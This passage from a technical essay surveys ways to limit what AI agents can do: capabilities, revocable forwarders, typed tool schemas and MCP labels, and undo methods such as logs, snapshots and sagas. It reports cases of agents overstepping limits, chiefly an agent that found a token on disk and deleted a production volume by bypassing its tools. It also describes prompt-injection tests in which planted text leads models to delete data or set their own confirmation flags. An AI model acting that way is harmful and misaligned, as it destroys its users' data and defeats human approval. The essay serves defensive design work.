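- **The agent cannot forge references or look inside the wrapper.** Miller and Shapiro point out that C++ fails here because it lets code turn whole numbers into references. Python lets code inspect the variables that a function has captured, so a script running in the same Python process as the wrapper could pull out `store`. An agent that can only send tool calls to a separate process doesn't have this opening.
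- **Nobody else who has `store` will delete files on the agent's behalf.** Suppose a nightly clean-up program has the full service and reads its instructions from one of the files. The agent can append "delete ledger.csv" and wait.

Miller and Shapiro describe the third case by distinguishing permission, which covers what a program may do directly, from authority, which covers every effect it can bring about, including through others. In the clean-up example, the agent has the authority to delete but not the permission. An inventory of an agent's tools and credentials records only permissions. When several agents share files and messages, an agent's authority could far exceed its permissions, because a language model may follow an instruction it finds in a file.

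### Taking a capability back

Capability systems can revoke access using a method Redell described in 1974. The owner gives a program an intermediate object that forwards calls to the resource, instead of the resource itself, and keeps a switch that turns the forwarding off. Critics long thought revocation was impossible in these systems because nobody else can remove a reference once a program has it.

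```
function make_revocable(target):
    forwarder = object with
        any call m(arguments):  return target.m(arguments)
    switch = object with
        revoke():               target = nothing
    return forwarder, switch

temporary_log, switch = make_revocable(log)
run_agent(tools = [temporary_log])
switch.revoke()
```

The forwarder and `revoke` share the variable `target`, which refers to the log. After `revoke` sets it to nothing, the agent still has its reference to the forwarder, but calls through it no longer reach the log. If the agent had passed the forwarder to a second agent, that agent would lose access at the same moment, because it also reached the log through the forwarder. The scheme works only if the log never returns a direct reference to itself. Revoking access also doesn't reverse anything the agent has already done.

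A forwarder can add other conditions in the same way, such as a time limit, a maximum number of calls or a list of permitted file names. Developers can stack wrappers, because each one is an object that another can wrap. In the example above, `temporary_log` is a revocable version of an append-only version of the store.

### Agent libOS keeps tools and rights apart

Some agents now change their own tools, which makes it harder to limit what they can reach. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents a layer of software for such agents that sits between the model and the computer. An agent running on it can load new instructions, write tools for itself and start child agents. Zhang's central rule is that these changes may alter what an agent can ask for, but not what it may affect. A tool the agent has just written must go through the same checked operations as the built-in ones.

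In Agent libOS a capability is a record that identifies a resource, the permitted uses, an expiry time, the number of uses left and the chain of programs that passed it on. A child agent can receive the same rights as its parent or fewer. Before each operation the system evaluates a condition with six parts, here in simplified form:

admit = running ∧ capability ∧ task limit ∧ approval ∧ budget ∧ typed operation

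An agent can perform an operation only if its process is running and has a matching capability, the operation falls within the limit for the current task, a policy or a person approves it, enough budget remains, and the call uses one of the system's own operations. Approving a call therefore doesn't supply a capability the agent lacks, so a user who approves every permission prompt out of habit can't enlarge the agent's rights that way.

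The system looks up these records and refuses calls that don't match, so they serve as a default-deny filter, not as references in Miller's sense. The filter protects only the routes that pass through it, and Zhang acknowledges that some do not. A local MCP server runs as an ordinary program with the host account's rights, and an agent with separate permission to run an interpreter can call Git without the restrictions on the system's own Git tools.

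Zhang tested Agent libOS on 33 scripted tasks involving files, shells, child agents and remote services, each with its allowed and forbidden effects declared. The comparison included three simpler designs and versions of Agent libOS with one part removed.

| Design | Safe tasks, of 33 | Unauthorised effects, of all effects | Allowed actions wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent libOS | 33 | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |
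| Without narrowing of child agents' rights | 32 | 1 of 120 | 0 of 119 |
| Without separation of agents' memory | 31 | 2 of 121 | 0 of 119 |
| Without approval at the operation | 33 | 0 of 118 | 0 of 118 |
| Tools called directly | 13 | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Tools with a confirmation step | 13 | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
| Tools allowed or blocked by category | 13 | 20 of 29 | 15 of 24 |

These tests replayed fixed plans without a model, so they show that the checks are connected to the operations they should guard, but give little evidence about whether a determined agent could get around them. The three simple designs are also weak comparisons, because Zhang built them by leaving out the parts under study. The versions with only one part missing are more informative. Removing the approval step let no unauthorised effects through, and removing the narrowing of child agents' rights let one through,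 but differences of one or two effects are too small to rank the parts.

A second test used a real model in 12 runs, three each of repository maintenance, customer service in a browser, research and data analysis. All 12 were safe and completed the task. In the customer service runs, the agent had to ignore an instruction planted in a customer's message and issue a single partial refund. Its connection had no operation for cancelling an order, so it could not cancel one whatever the message said. The 12 clean runs are encouraging but weak evidence, since a system that failed one time in five would still get through all 12 about 7% of the time.

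### AgenticOS leaves undeclared operations out

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that comes closer to making certain outcomes impossible by design. Before an agent starts, it submits a manifest, a structured list of the documents, network addresses and tools its task requires. A builder program then creates an environment containing only the matching operations. If the manifest mentions no network access, the environment has no code for making network calls, so there are none for a filter to block.

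The design permanently excludes the general operations that ordinary programs rely on, such as opening any file or starting any program, and replaces them with narrower ones like `ReadDeclaredDoc` and `SendMessage`. A gateway outside the agent's environment keeps all passwords and keys, so the PocketOS agent would have found no token on the disk. The agent gets only the right to request particular actions for its task.

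Zhao and colleagues describe AgenticOS as a conceptual architecture and report no tests of it, so the paper is mainly useful for showing what a strict design would require. Existing software would have to be modified to run inside it. The design must also keep narrow operations from combining to give the agent broader powers, which is hard. For example, the proposed operations include `ApplyPatch`, which changes code, and `RunUnitTest`, which runs tests. An agent that can change a test and then run it can execute code of its own choosing, so the tests would have to run under the same restrictions as the agent. If `WriteDeclaredDoc` can replace a document's contents, the agent could also destroy any document the manifest allows it to write to.

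### IntentCap lets a model draft the grant

People who have to write a manifest for every task will probably request more access than they need. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) presents IntentCap, a system in which a language model drafts each grant and fixed code checks it. The grants are short-lived and are called leases. Each lease covers one operation and specifies its target, arguments, budget and expiry.

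Every field in a lease has one permitted source. The user's request supplies the goal, the destinations and any approvals. Workflow instructions supply the procedure, and tool definitions supply the form of the call. Tool results and documents may supply only the values that the task processes. The model can propose a lease narrower than the user's request, but the checker rejects any broader lease.

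In one example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDF files and create one issue (a problem report) in the GitHub repository `org/proj`. Hidden text in one PDF tells the agent to use `attacker/repo` instead. The checker searches the user's request for the passage that named the repository. The request names `org/proj` but not `attacker/repo`, so the checker rejects the altered call even if the hidden text has completely misled the model. An accepted lease permits one issue and expires when the agent creates it.

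Hardy's compiler failed because the system combined a name from one party with a right from another, without checking who supplied the name. IntentCap keeps ordinary names but records who supplied each one. An access list can permit the agent to create GitHub issues, but it can't express the rule that the repository name must not come from a PDF.

Zheng and colleagues tested the checker on recorded events from four existing benchmarks. It accepted none of the 3,746 security-sensitive events that it should have rejected. On legitimate work, IntentCap covered all 3,813 reference actions and passed 2,554 of 2,556 checks against known correct answers. When they removed the distinctions between the four sources, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of 3,823 events (94%). When they merged only two of the sources, it wrongly accepted between 43% and 50%. These figures partly reflect the choice of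 tests, because three of the four benchmarks consist of attempts to plant instructions in material the agent reads.

The results are preliminary. Replaying old events doesn't show what happens when an attacker adapts to the checker, for instance by trying to get a document labelled as part of the user's request. Zheng and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work, along with complete tests with a working agent and measurements of the delay that checking adds. Their labelling is also strict about ambiguous cases. When a user pastes a document into a message, the prototype doesn't let the pasted text supply any rights, which is safe but will sometimes block what the user meant.

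### Does anyone know which rights a task needs?

The most serious practical objection to capabilities for agents is that somebody must choose them before the work begins. A programmer can list what a calculator needs, but what an agent needs to fix a bug depends on where the bug is, which nobody knows yet. Zheng and colleagues start from this problem, and Zhao and colleagues add that no program can work out in general what another program will do, so analysing the agent's code won't supply the list either. If the grant is too small, the agent stops halfway. Users who have seen that happen a few times will grant everything, which removes the protection.

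People's instructions often show which rights a program needs. With `cat < foo.txt`, the user names the file and grants access to it in one step. Miller and Shapiro mention a pattern called the Powerbox, which does the same for graphical programs. A trusted file picker has the user's full rights, and the program receives only the file the user selects. This works well when the user points to specific things, but less well for open-ended requests such as "find out why the tests fail". IntentCap has the same limitation because it derives the user's rights from selected files, named destinations and explicit approvals.

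An agent can also start with few rights and gain more during the task. Agent libOS lets an agent request more permissions, within limits fixed when the agent starts. But each request goes to a person or a policy, so this approach has the same weaknesses as approval prompts. It will help only if requests for dangerous rights are rare enough to stand out.

The difficulty of predicting every right a task requires matters much less for irreversible actions, because developers only need to identify the few rights that could cause a permanent loss and decide whether the task plausibly requires those. Fixing a credential mismatch in a test environment could involve reading almost any file in the project, but it should not require deleting a production volume. Wrongly withholding a right is also less harmful than wrongly granting one, as Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for fail-safe defaults implies.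 If an agent lacks a right it needs, it reports a failure that someone can fix in minutes, but an unneeded right may go unnoticed until the agent uses it.

An agent whose task is to delete things, such as old branches, needs permission to delete them. A capability can restrict it to particular branches, but someone has to choose them correctly, and the agent can still delete any of those branches. Such tasks need a way to restore what the agent deletes or to delay the deletion.

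### A capability for managing domains

Crane's token gave far more access than managing domains required. Hardy's compiler also had too much access, since it needed to write one file but could write to a whole directory. A user gave the compiler the name of the billing file, whereas the PocketOS agent picked the volume itself. Tying names to rights would have saved the billing records, but the agent already had both the volume's identifier and a token that was valid for it, so PocketOS needed a narrower right.

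A true capability for the job would have had two operations:

```
function make_domain_manager(railway, service):
    return object with
        add(domain):     railway.add_domain(service, domain)
        remove(domain):  railway.remove_domain(service, domain)
```

Here `railway` is a connection with full rights, which stays inside the wrapper because nothing returns it. Neither operation accepts a volume identifier. Railway could have offered this limited access as a type of token, or Crane could have provided it himself through a small service that kept the full token and accepted only these two requests.

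The command-line program would still have needed a credential for that service, and the agent might still have found it on the disk. But at worst, the agent could have removed PocketOS's domains, leaving the database untouched. Customers would have been unable to reach the site at its usual address until somebody added the domains again. If Crane had used a forwarder and switched it off after setting up the domains, the credential in the file would no longer have worked.

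In a system built entirely on capabilities, the agent could not have gained the right by reading a file, because that gives a program only text, not references. Ordinary developers' machines don't work this way, so the narrow service is the more realistic fix. It would have to run under an account or on a machine whose files the agent cannot read, since a copy of the full token anywhere the agent could reach would make the deletion possible again.

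## Can types make a destructive call impossible to write?

The domain manager in the last section protects PocketOS's volumes because neither of its operations accepts a volume identifier. A type is a rule about which values an argument can take. If an interface's types leave no way to express a deletion, an agent cannot request one through that interface. How well this works depends on how narrow the types are and whether a program checks them.

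### What a tool schema enforces

The harness sends the model a definition of each tool. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the July revision of the standard's rules, a definition includes a name, a description and an input schema. The schema lists the tool's arguments, gives each a type such as text or whole number, and states which ones a call must include. It can also enumerate the permitted values:

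```
set_booking_status
    booking_id:  whole number, required
    status:      "confirmed", "collected" or "returned", required
    no other arguments
```

A call with the status "deleted" or an extra argument such as `force` does not fit this schema. The tool's author has to include the last line because JSON Schema, the language MCP uses for these definitions, allows extra arguments by default.

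A schema restricts calls only if a program checks them against it. Some model providers run this check while the model is writing. A model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step the provider's software rules out every token that would break the schema, so the model cannot finish a malformed call. But a script written by the agent can still send the server anything, so the server's own check matters more. MCP requires servers to validate all inputs and treats a call to an unknown tool as an error. Both checks cover only the form of a call, so a call with a well-formed booking number can pass even if the booking belongs to the wrong customer.

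A tool can also declare a schema for its results, which the server must then follow. This helps the agent read the results but does not limit what the tool changes.

The July revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) lets input schemas use the full vocabulary of JSON Schema 2020-12, including alternatives and conditions. A schema can now require a mileage reading whenever the status is "returned", for example. Tool authors rarely get the syntax wrong. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports no fatal schema errors among 2,766 tools on 195 randomly chosen servers, but a valid schema can still permit almost any input.

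### From a query to a list of functions

Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a tool of this permissive kind. Its `execute_sql` runs commands in SQL, the standard language for databases, and takes the command as a single text argument. Google's own examples for the tool include deleting a row, dropping a table and dropping a whole dataset. To the schema, all of these are just text. Suppose a car rental company gives an agent a similar tool for its bookings:

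```
run_sql
    query:  text
```

Every destructive command that the database understands remains expressible, within the rights of the account that runs it. The agent can drop the bookings table, delete all its rows or overwrite them. A narrower version replaces the text with an enumerated verb:

```
change_booking
    verb:        "read", "add", "update" or "delete"
    booking_id:  whole number
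    details:     customer, car, start date, end date
```

The agent can no longer drop the table or empty it with one call, because no verb does that. It can still delete every booking by repeating the "delete" call for each booking number. Taking "delete" off the list would not be enough, since "update" can overwrite a booking's details with nonsense.

The third version has no general verb, only a function for each thing the agent needs to do:

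```
find_bookings      (customer_id, start date, end date)
add_booking        (customer_id, car_id, start date, end date)
request_new_dates  (booking_id, start date, end date)
add_note           (booking_id, note: text)
```

The first function reads, and the other three only add rows. `request_new_dates` stores the new dates in a separate row and keeps the old ones. No call removes or overwrites a record, so no sequence of calls does either. The agent can still add false bookings, but the true ones remain.

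`add_note` accepts free text, which is safe as long as no program executes that text. If the server pastes the note into an SQL command, for example, a carefully worded note can end that command and start another.

A single argument of that kind undoes the redesign. Adding a tool never removes states from Reach(*s*), the set of states the agent can produce, so if the company offers the four functions but keeps `run_sql` for unusual cases, the agent can still do everything it could with `run_sql` alone. A shell has the same effect if the agent can use it to start a database program and log in.

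An agent limited to the four functions also cannot answer a question that nobody foresaw, such as which cars customers return late most often. A company can still allow free-text queries for such questions if something other than the argument's type blocks destructive ones, such as a database account without write permission. Google offers a separate read-only tool and advises using it where possible.

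### Types that record what has already happened

Programmers who use typed languages have a rule for designing data, which is to make illegal states unrepresentable. Suppose a booking record has one field for whether the customer has cancelled and another for the refund. A faulty program can then store a refund for a booking that nobody cancelled. If there are instead two types of record, an active booking without a refund field and a cancelled booking with one, no program can store a refund for an active booking, and nobody has to check for that error.

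The same idea can control when a program may perform an operation. In the pseudocode below, a volume's type changes once a backup exists.

```
function back_up(volume: Volume)              returns BackedUpVolume
function delete_volume(volume: BackedUpVolume)  returns nothing
```

Only `back_up` produces a `BackedUpVolume`, so the compiler rejects any program that passes `delete_volume` a volume without backing it up first. However, this protects the data only if the backup survives the deletion. Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting a `BackedUpVolume` made that way would have deleted the backups too. The type also shows only that a backup was made, and someone may delete that backup before the program deletes the volume.

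Separate tool calls lose this protection, because each one arrives as its own message and a volume's identifier is the same text before and after the backup. The server can restore it by having `back_up` return a new identifier, called a handle, that `delete_volume` requires. Model Context Protocol recommends handles for tools that depend on earlier calls, such as those for a shopping basket. It warns that a handle is "a name, not a capability", so a server that can identify the caller should check on every call whether that caller may use the handle. The server then enforces the order of operations by checking the handle when `delete_volume` is called, which works as long as no other tool deletes volumes without that check.

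A handle helps only if the agent has to do the required work to get one. Many servers use a weaker safeguard, an argument such as `confirm` that must be true before the tool deletes anything, and the model can set it itself. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five low-cost models and a small note-keeping server. The user asked the agent to delete a note called "old draft", and text planted in the list of notes told it to delete "tax records 2025" as well. When the planted text did not mention the `confirm` argument, the models tried to delete the tax records 169 times and succeeded 127 times, each time by setting the argument themselves. The schema checked only that `confirm` was true or false, so it could not verify that a person had agreed.

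### Labels that nothing enforces

Annotations in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are labels that a tool's author supplies alongside the schema in the tool's definition. They can mark a tool as read-only or destructive, and indicate whether repeating a call has any further effect and whether the tool deals with outside parties. The July text still treats them as untrusted by default. In their March post, MCP's maintainers wrote that annotations "aren't enforcement" and asked anyone who proposes a new one to decide whether it is a hint or a contract. An annotation that is useful only if it is true belongs in the software that grants access or runs the tool. A read-only label and a database account without write rights may look alike in a list of tools, but only the account prevents writes.

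In the *Random Draw* sample, 58.8% of tools had no labels, and each server labelled either all of its tools or none. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined 98,291 tools on servers they could reach over the internet. Among servers that used labels, the most common combination of labels covered a median of 79.4% of a server's tools, so the labels often do little to distinguish one tool from another.

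Most client software ignores the destructive label. Yao and colleagues traced how 41 open-source applications and developer toolkits handle an ordinary MCP call. By default, 32 of them had no approval step. In 39, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing, because the software either required approval for such calls with or without the label, or never required it. Only OpenAI's Codex used the annotations to decide whether to require approval. On the server side, an estimated 90% of destructive tools in the official registry had no confirmation step of their own.

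Clients could make better use of the labels by asking users to approve every tool not marked as safe. Yao and colleagues calculate that, in the 25 applications studied, this would cut the share of destructive tools that run without enforced approval from 60.7% to 5.4%. The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools whose authors labelled them read-only or non-destructive. But users would also face prompts for 82.6% of the tools that merely looked destructive, up from 32.5%. This is a serious drawback because people readily approve frequent prompts.

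### Do models heed the labels?

A label might still help if the model considered it when choosing a call. *CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) tested this in November by extending the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of how well models use tools. Its longer tasks involve 128 functions in simulated services such as a file system, a messaging app and a travel agency. The original test compares final states and results but ignores unnecessary calls, so a model can delete a file and recreate it without losing points.

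Kovalenko and Redchych ran every function in the simulators and compared the state before and after. They found 79 functions that only read and 49 that write. Two people and two Claude models then judged which of the writes were destructive, meaning that they delete or overwrite data, reach other people, move money or act in the physical world. At least one of the four judged 24 functions destructive, and all 24 were counted. Both models included `echo`, which can replace a file's contents, but neither person did. A designer who removes only the functions whose names suggest deletion would take out `rm` and leave `echo`.

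The experiment then added MCP-style labels to the function descriptions, without telling the models to use them. Eight models each worked through 800 conversations, and none showed a measurable change in success. Unrequested destructive calls fell slightly for three models and rose for five. Claude Haiku 5.5 went from 201 such calls to 193, and Falcon3-7B from 366 to 464. Seven of the eight were small open models, with at most eight billion parameters, and stronger models might make better use of the labels. An explicit instruction might also help, but Kovalenko and Redchych did not try one.

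Models also differ in how carefully they act, which the original leaderboard doesn't show. Llama-xLAM-2-8B passed 77.0% of the basic conversations, but only 62.5% when an unrequested destructive call or a repeated write counted as a failure. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell only from 71.5% to 69.0% and took the lead. Models rarely asked for permission, even when a scripted user was available to answer. Of the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, no model completed more than six with every such call confirmed.

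One part of the test withholds a function that the task needs, so the correct response is to make no call. Several models called a destructive function instead. Unrequested destructive calls by xLAM-2-3B rose from 17 in the basic conversations to 129, and those by Granite-3.2-8B rose from 21 to 118. Leaving a function out of an interface can therefore do harm if destructive functions remain.

### TACIT checks the agent's program before it runs

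Tool schemas check one call at a time, but TACIT, the system presented in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), checks whole programs. The agent writes short programs in Scala 3, which run only if they pass the compiler's type checks. These programs can reach files, networks and other software only through a library that the researchers wrote.

TACIT's types record which capabilities a value can use. The list is called a capture set, and it appears in braces:

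```
(s: String) => f.write(s)       has type  String ->{f} Unit
(s: String) => s.toUpperCase    has type  String -> String
```

The first function takes some text and writes it to the file `f`, so its capture set contains `f`. The second only converts text to capitals, so its capture set is empty. The compiler can therefore verify that the second function, which programmers call a pure function, cannot write, send or delete anything.

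TACIT protects a secret document by wrapping it in a type called `Classified`. The agent can transform the contents only with a pure function, so a program that tries to send them over the network does not compile. If the agent prints the document, it receives a row of asterisks, while the user sees the real text through a separate channel. The agent can also pass the document to a trusted model on the user's own machine, and the model's answer stays wrapped.

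Other types limit how long the agent has access. A program asks for a folder and receives a capability that works only inside one block of code. It might try to keep the access by returning a function that reads the folder later:

```
val later = requestFileSystem("/contracts"): folder =>
    () => folder.access("/contracts/a.txt").read()
```

The returned function has `folder` in its capture set, but the name `folder` is not in scope outside the block, so the type of the block's result cannot include it. The compiler therefore rejects the program before it can run, whereas the forwarder in the last section cut off access while the agent was running.

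These guarantees would fail if the agent could bypass the types. Scala normally allows casts, which tell the compiler to treat a value as having another type, and reflection, which lets a program find and call an object's hidden parts. TACIT compiles the agent's code in a restricted "safe mode" that forbids reflection, unchecked casts, and other features that can drop a capability from a type. Agent code can call only library modules that are also safe, but a library author may declare a module safe by hand, and the compiler accepts the declaration without proof.

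Users must trust the compiler, the library, the system that runs the compiled code and the local model if they use one, but not the agent or the cloud model behind it. Some limits, including those on which folders, commands and websites the program can use, are checked only while it runs. Commands are the weak point because any program the agent starts runs outside Scala's type system. An example in the library's documentation permits `python`, which can run a script that deletes anything its account can delete. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend permitting only a short list of specific commands and, for critical work, running the whole system in a sandbox.

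### What the TACIT trials measured

The main safety test gave an agent a software project with a folder of passwords, keys and confidential documents. Each model had 131 trials with the secrets wrapped in `Classified` and 131 with the secrets as ordinary text. In each set, 120 trials paired each of 12 normal tasks with each of 10 planted instructions, and in the other 11 the user asked for secrets directly or under a pretext. The table gives the share of all trials in which no secret appeared in the agent's output, and the share of the 120 paired trials in which the agent completed the normal task correctly.

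| Model | No leak, typed secrets | No leak, ordinary text | Tasks completed, typed secrets | Tasks completed, ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 83.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Most of the leaks came from the 11 trials with a hostile user, where Sonnet leaked secrets twice and MiniMax eight times. Planted instructions succeeded only three times, all with MiniMax. The two perfect scores come from attacks that the team wrote itself, and since the types rule out direct leaks by design, the scores mainly suggest that the implementation has no obvious holes. Sonnet's lower completion rate with ordinary text may be an artefact, because it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack.

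Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT with two other models on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that tests agents against planted instructions. Of 1,926 attacks, one counted as a success: the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review that recommended another. The effect on useful work was mixed. With OpenAI's o4-mini, TACIT completed 52.9% of office tasks, compared with 81.4% for CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks untrusted data while a program runs. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT completed 64.3% of travel tasks, compared with 1.4% for CaMeL.

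Agents performed about as well with TACIT as with ordinary tool calls. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, three models each scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with TACIT in both settings. The team credits the structured results and the compiler's error messages, so the gain probably comes from writing typed programs and not from the safety restrictions. At most 7.9% of the programs needed another attempt after an error. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 43.3% to 41.7% with TACIT, a difference of five bugs that could easily be chance.

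The safety trials counted leaked secrets, not deletions. Types prevent a destructive call only if the designer leaves that call out of the interface. The airline interface still offered `cancelReservation`, which accepts any reservation number as text, so a program that cancels the wrong booking compiles. In the file library, every file handle has a `delete()` operation, so an agent with access to a folder can erase what is in it.

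The designer can do that in TACIT by giving the agent a different handle. In slightly simplified Scala:

```
class AppendOnlyFile(private val file: FileEntry^):
    def read(): String = file.read()
    def append(text: String): Unit = file.append(text)
```

A program that calls `delete()` on an `AppendOnlyFile` does not compile. `AppendOnlyFile` is the append-only wrapper from the last section, but here the agent's code cannot reach the private `file` inside it, because safe mode forbids reflection. The library would also have to withhold `requestFileSystem`, which returns ordinary handles, and any command that can delete files. Odersky and colleagues did not include a handle like this in their trials.

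### The PocketOS call under a typed interface

The identifier in the PocketOS agent's request gave no sign that the volume held production data. A typed interface could have used a separate type for test volumes:

```
function list_staging_volumes(project)         returns list of StagingVolume
function delete_volume(volume: StagingVolume)  returns nothing
```

For this to work, `StagingVolume` has to mean that only the test environment uses the volume. Railway would have to check that against its own records every time, since the agent's mistake was to assume it. The live volume would then never appear in the list, and the server would reject its identifier. The agent could still delete a real test volume.

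A better interface for the agent's task would have had a function for replacing a test credential and no `delete_volume`. Railway took this approach in a set of agent tools that, according to its documentation, "doesn't include destructive actions by design". Keeping destructive actions out takes effort as an interface grows. A later list of Railway's tools includes `delete-feature-flag`, which is labeled as destructive, and `railway-agent`, which is for multi-step operations. If `railway-agent` passes free-text requests to a second agent, readers can learn little from its schema about what it can change.

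However, the PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's tools, and an interface that lets an agent write its own web requests is as open as one that accepts free-text queries. Typed tools would have prevented the deletion only if PocketOS had also taken away the agent's ability to send such requests, or the token that made Railway accept them.

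## When can an action be undone afterwards?

Some tasks, such as clearing out old records, require giving the agent permission to delete, and it may delete the wrong records. The owner can then recover only if some system kept enough information to restore the records or offset the loss.

Suppose a car rental company's AI agent tidies the bookings at 14:00 and deletes 200 current ones by mistake. At 15:00 a clerk sees car 31 listed as free and rents it to a customer called Lam, although a deleted booking had reserved it for another customer, Ortiz. Someone notices the deletion at 16:00. How much the company can recover depends on which of several recording methods it uses.

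### Logs of old and new values

Databases group changes into transactions. Either every change in a transaction takes effect, when the transaction commits, or none does. Most databases manage this with a write-ahead log, which means that they save a description of each change before they alter the data. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, lists what an entry contains, including the time, the object, and its old and new values. In shortened form, the rental company's log would include these entries:

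```
14:00  transaction 7  delete  booking 5512  old: Ortiz, car 31  new: none
15:00  transaction 8  add     booking 5713  old: none           new: Lam, car 31
```

The database can undo a transaction by going backwards through its log entries and restoring the old values. It can also rebuild data lost with a broken disk by starting from an old copy and applying the new values in order. An administrator can stop this rebuilding at an earlier point. Stopping at 13:59 would bring back all 200 bookings but not Lam's.

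A database can automatically undo a transaction's changes only until the transaction commits. Until then, it hides the changes from other users, so nobody can act on them. After the commit, somebody may already have acted on them. For example, if Ortiz's booking is cancelled and a clerk then gives car 31 to another customer, restoring the booking would promise the car to two people. According to Gray, only another transaction can correct a committed one. Some agent tools commit immediately, which leaves no time for the automatic undo. Waghmare and Sufi tested a database tool that commits each update before it returns a result, so a later rollback command had no open transaction to undo.

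Writing back an old value can also erase someone else's work. If an agent wrongly adds 50 euros to an account containing 100 and a customer then pays in 20, the balance is 170. Restoring it to 100 would lose the customer's payment. Gray proposes logging the difference instead of the old value, so that the undo subtracts 50 and leaves 120. This works for additions and subtractions because their order doesn't matter, but Gray did not know how far it would generalise.

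A log records only the changes made through the database. A command that deletes the underlying storage volume removes the data files, and also the log if it is on the same volume. Gray recommended keeping logs on several devices that fail independently, but he was thinking of hardware failures. If one credential can erase all the devices, it is still possible to lose all the logs at once.

### Snapshots and branches

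A snapshot records a whole folder or volume at one moment. Modern storage systems use copy-on-write to avoid copying everything. At first, the snapshot is only a list of the volume's blocks. When a program changes a block, the system writes the new contents elsewhere and keeps the old block for the snapshot. Taking a snapshot is therefore almost instant, and it uses space only as the data changes. A branch works the same way but can itself be changed, so two versions of a large database can exist side by side and share every block that neither has altered.

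Restoring a snapshot from 13:50 would bring back the 200 bookings but delete Lam's, because a snapshot does not separate the agent's changes from everyone else's. In a small case of this that Waghmare and Sufi produced, an agent's tool created a database table, another user added a row, and the standard undo dropped the table with the row in it. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a test that compared only the starting and final states would have passed.

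A snapshot that shares blocks with the live volume is also a poor backup. If the disk fails, both are lost, and deleting the volume may delete its snapshots too.

Restoring an old state can destroy newer data. Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, used a commercial storage server that could return to an old snapshot in about eight seconds, but doing so destroyed every later snapshot. They wanted to be able to undo an undo, so their software took a new snapshot and then copied the old files forward, which took almost ten minutes for a mail server with 10,000 accounts. A plain "restore" tool gives an agent another way to lose data, unless the tool saves the current state first.

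### Versioned storage and soft delete

Versioned storage keeps the old value of an object whenever a program changes it. Gray compares this to accounting, where nobody alters the books and a new entry corrects an error. Each object has a history of values, with the period in which each was current:

```
booking 5512:  Ortiz, car 31   from 1 March 09:20 until today 14:00
               deleted         from today 14:00
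```

With a complete history, a program can read the bookings as they were at 13:59, pick out the 200 that the agent deleted, and restore only those. Unlike snapshots, it has no gaps between recorded points. But it takes space, so most systems eventually discard old versions. Limiting the number of versions is riskier than limiting their age. If a store keeps only the ten latest versions of a file, an agent that rewrites the file in a loop can displace the last good version in seconds.

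An undo also has to target the right change. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's Git tests, a contributor committed work after the agent did. The documented undo steps back by one commit, so it removed the contributor's commit and left the agent's in place. When a guard first checked whether the agent's commit was still the newest, it blocked the undo and preserved the contributor's work.

Soft delete is a cheaper method that covers only deletion. The system marks the object as deleted, hides it, and removes it for good after a fixed time:

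```
function delete(item):    item.deleted_at = now
function restore(item):   item.deleted_at = nothing
function purge():         remove every item deleted more than 48 hours ago
```

Until `purge` removes a soft-deleted item, clearing one mark restores it without changing anyone else's work. Soft delete doesn't save old values, so it doesn't help if the agent overwrites a booking. An agent that can call `purge` with a shorter time limit, or set the server's clock forward, can still destroy the item.

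### Compensation

None of these methods determines what the company should do about car 31. The company can restore Ortiz's booking and offer Lam another car at a discount. This is compensation, which means taking a new action to offset an earlier one.

Gray's example is a travel agency. A customer thinks of a trip as one purchase, but the agency makes separate deals with an airline, a hotel and a car rental firm, and it cannot withdraw from any of them on its own. To cancel the trip, it has to cancel with each company. Gray proposed that every step should return the name and inputs of its compensating action, which the system would keep in a log that users can see. Where no automatic compensation exists, the entry could send a person a request for help.

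Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, approached the matter from database performance. Some transactions last so long that they delay many shorter ones, because they hold on to the data they use. A saga splits such a transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, and other users' transactions can run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence completes or compensating transactions run to amend the part that did. If the last step of a trip fails, the sequence would typically look like this:

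book flight → book hotel → book car (fails) → cancel hotel → cancel flight

A saga therefore has to record an offsetting action for every completed step. These actions produce a state that the participants can accept, but it may differ from the original. For example, an airline might charge a fee for cancelling a booking, or might have refused the seat to another passenger in the meantime. An offsetting action can also fail, and a second email cannot make the recipient forget the first. The next section includes measurements of how often such messages are sent.

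*Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, a survey of compensation methods, describes a field with many competing formalisms and no accepted standard theory. In practice, somebody who knows the business has to decide what counts as an acceptable offset for each operation. A language model can draft an offset, but it cannot look up in a database whether a discount satisfies Lam.

### When other people have already seen the result

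Brown and Patterson wanted administrators of an email server to be able to undo their own mistakes without losing users' mail. Studies they cite attributed roughly 20% to 50% of system outages to operator error. Their method has three steps:

1. **Rewind.** The system returns all stored data to a point before the mistake.
2. **Repair.** The administrator changes whatever caused the problem, with no restriction on what that may be.
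3. **Replay.** The system carries out the users' requests from the intervening period again.

Replay depends on a program that sits between the users and the server and records each request before the server handles it. The record describes what the user wanted, such as "delete this message", and refers to messages by permanent identifiers because ordinary message numbers change. Replaying the requests lets the repaired server handle them properly, whereas replaying the server's stored results would bring the mistake back.

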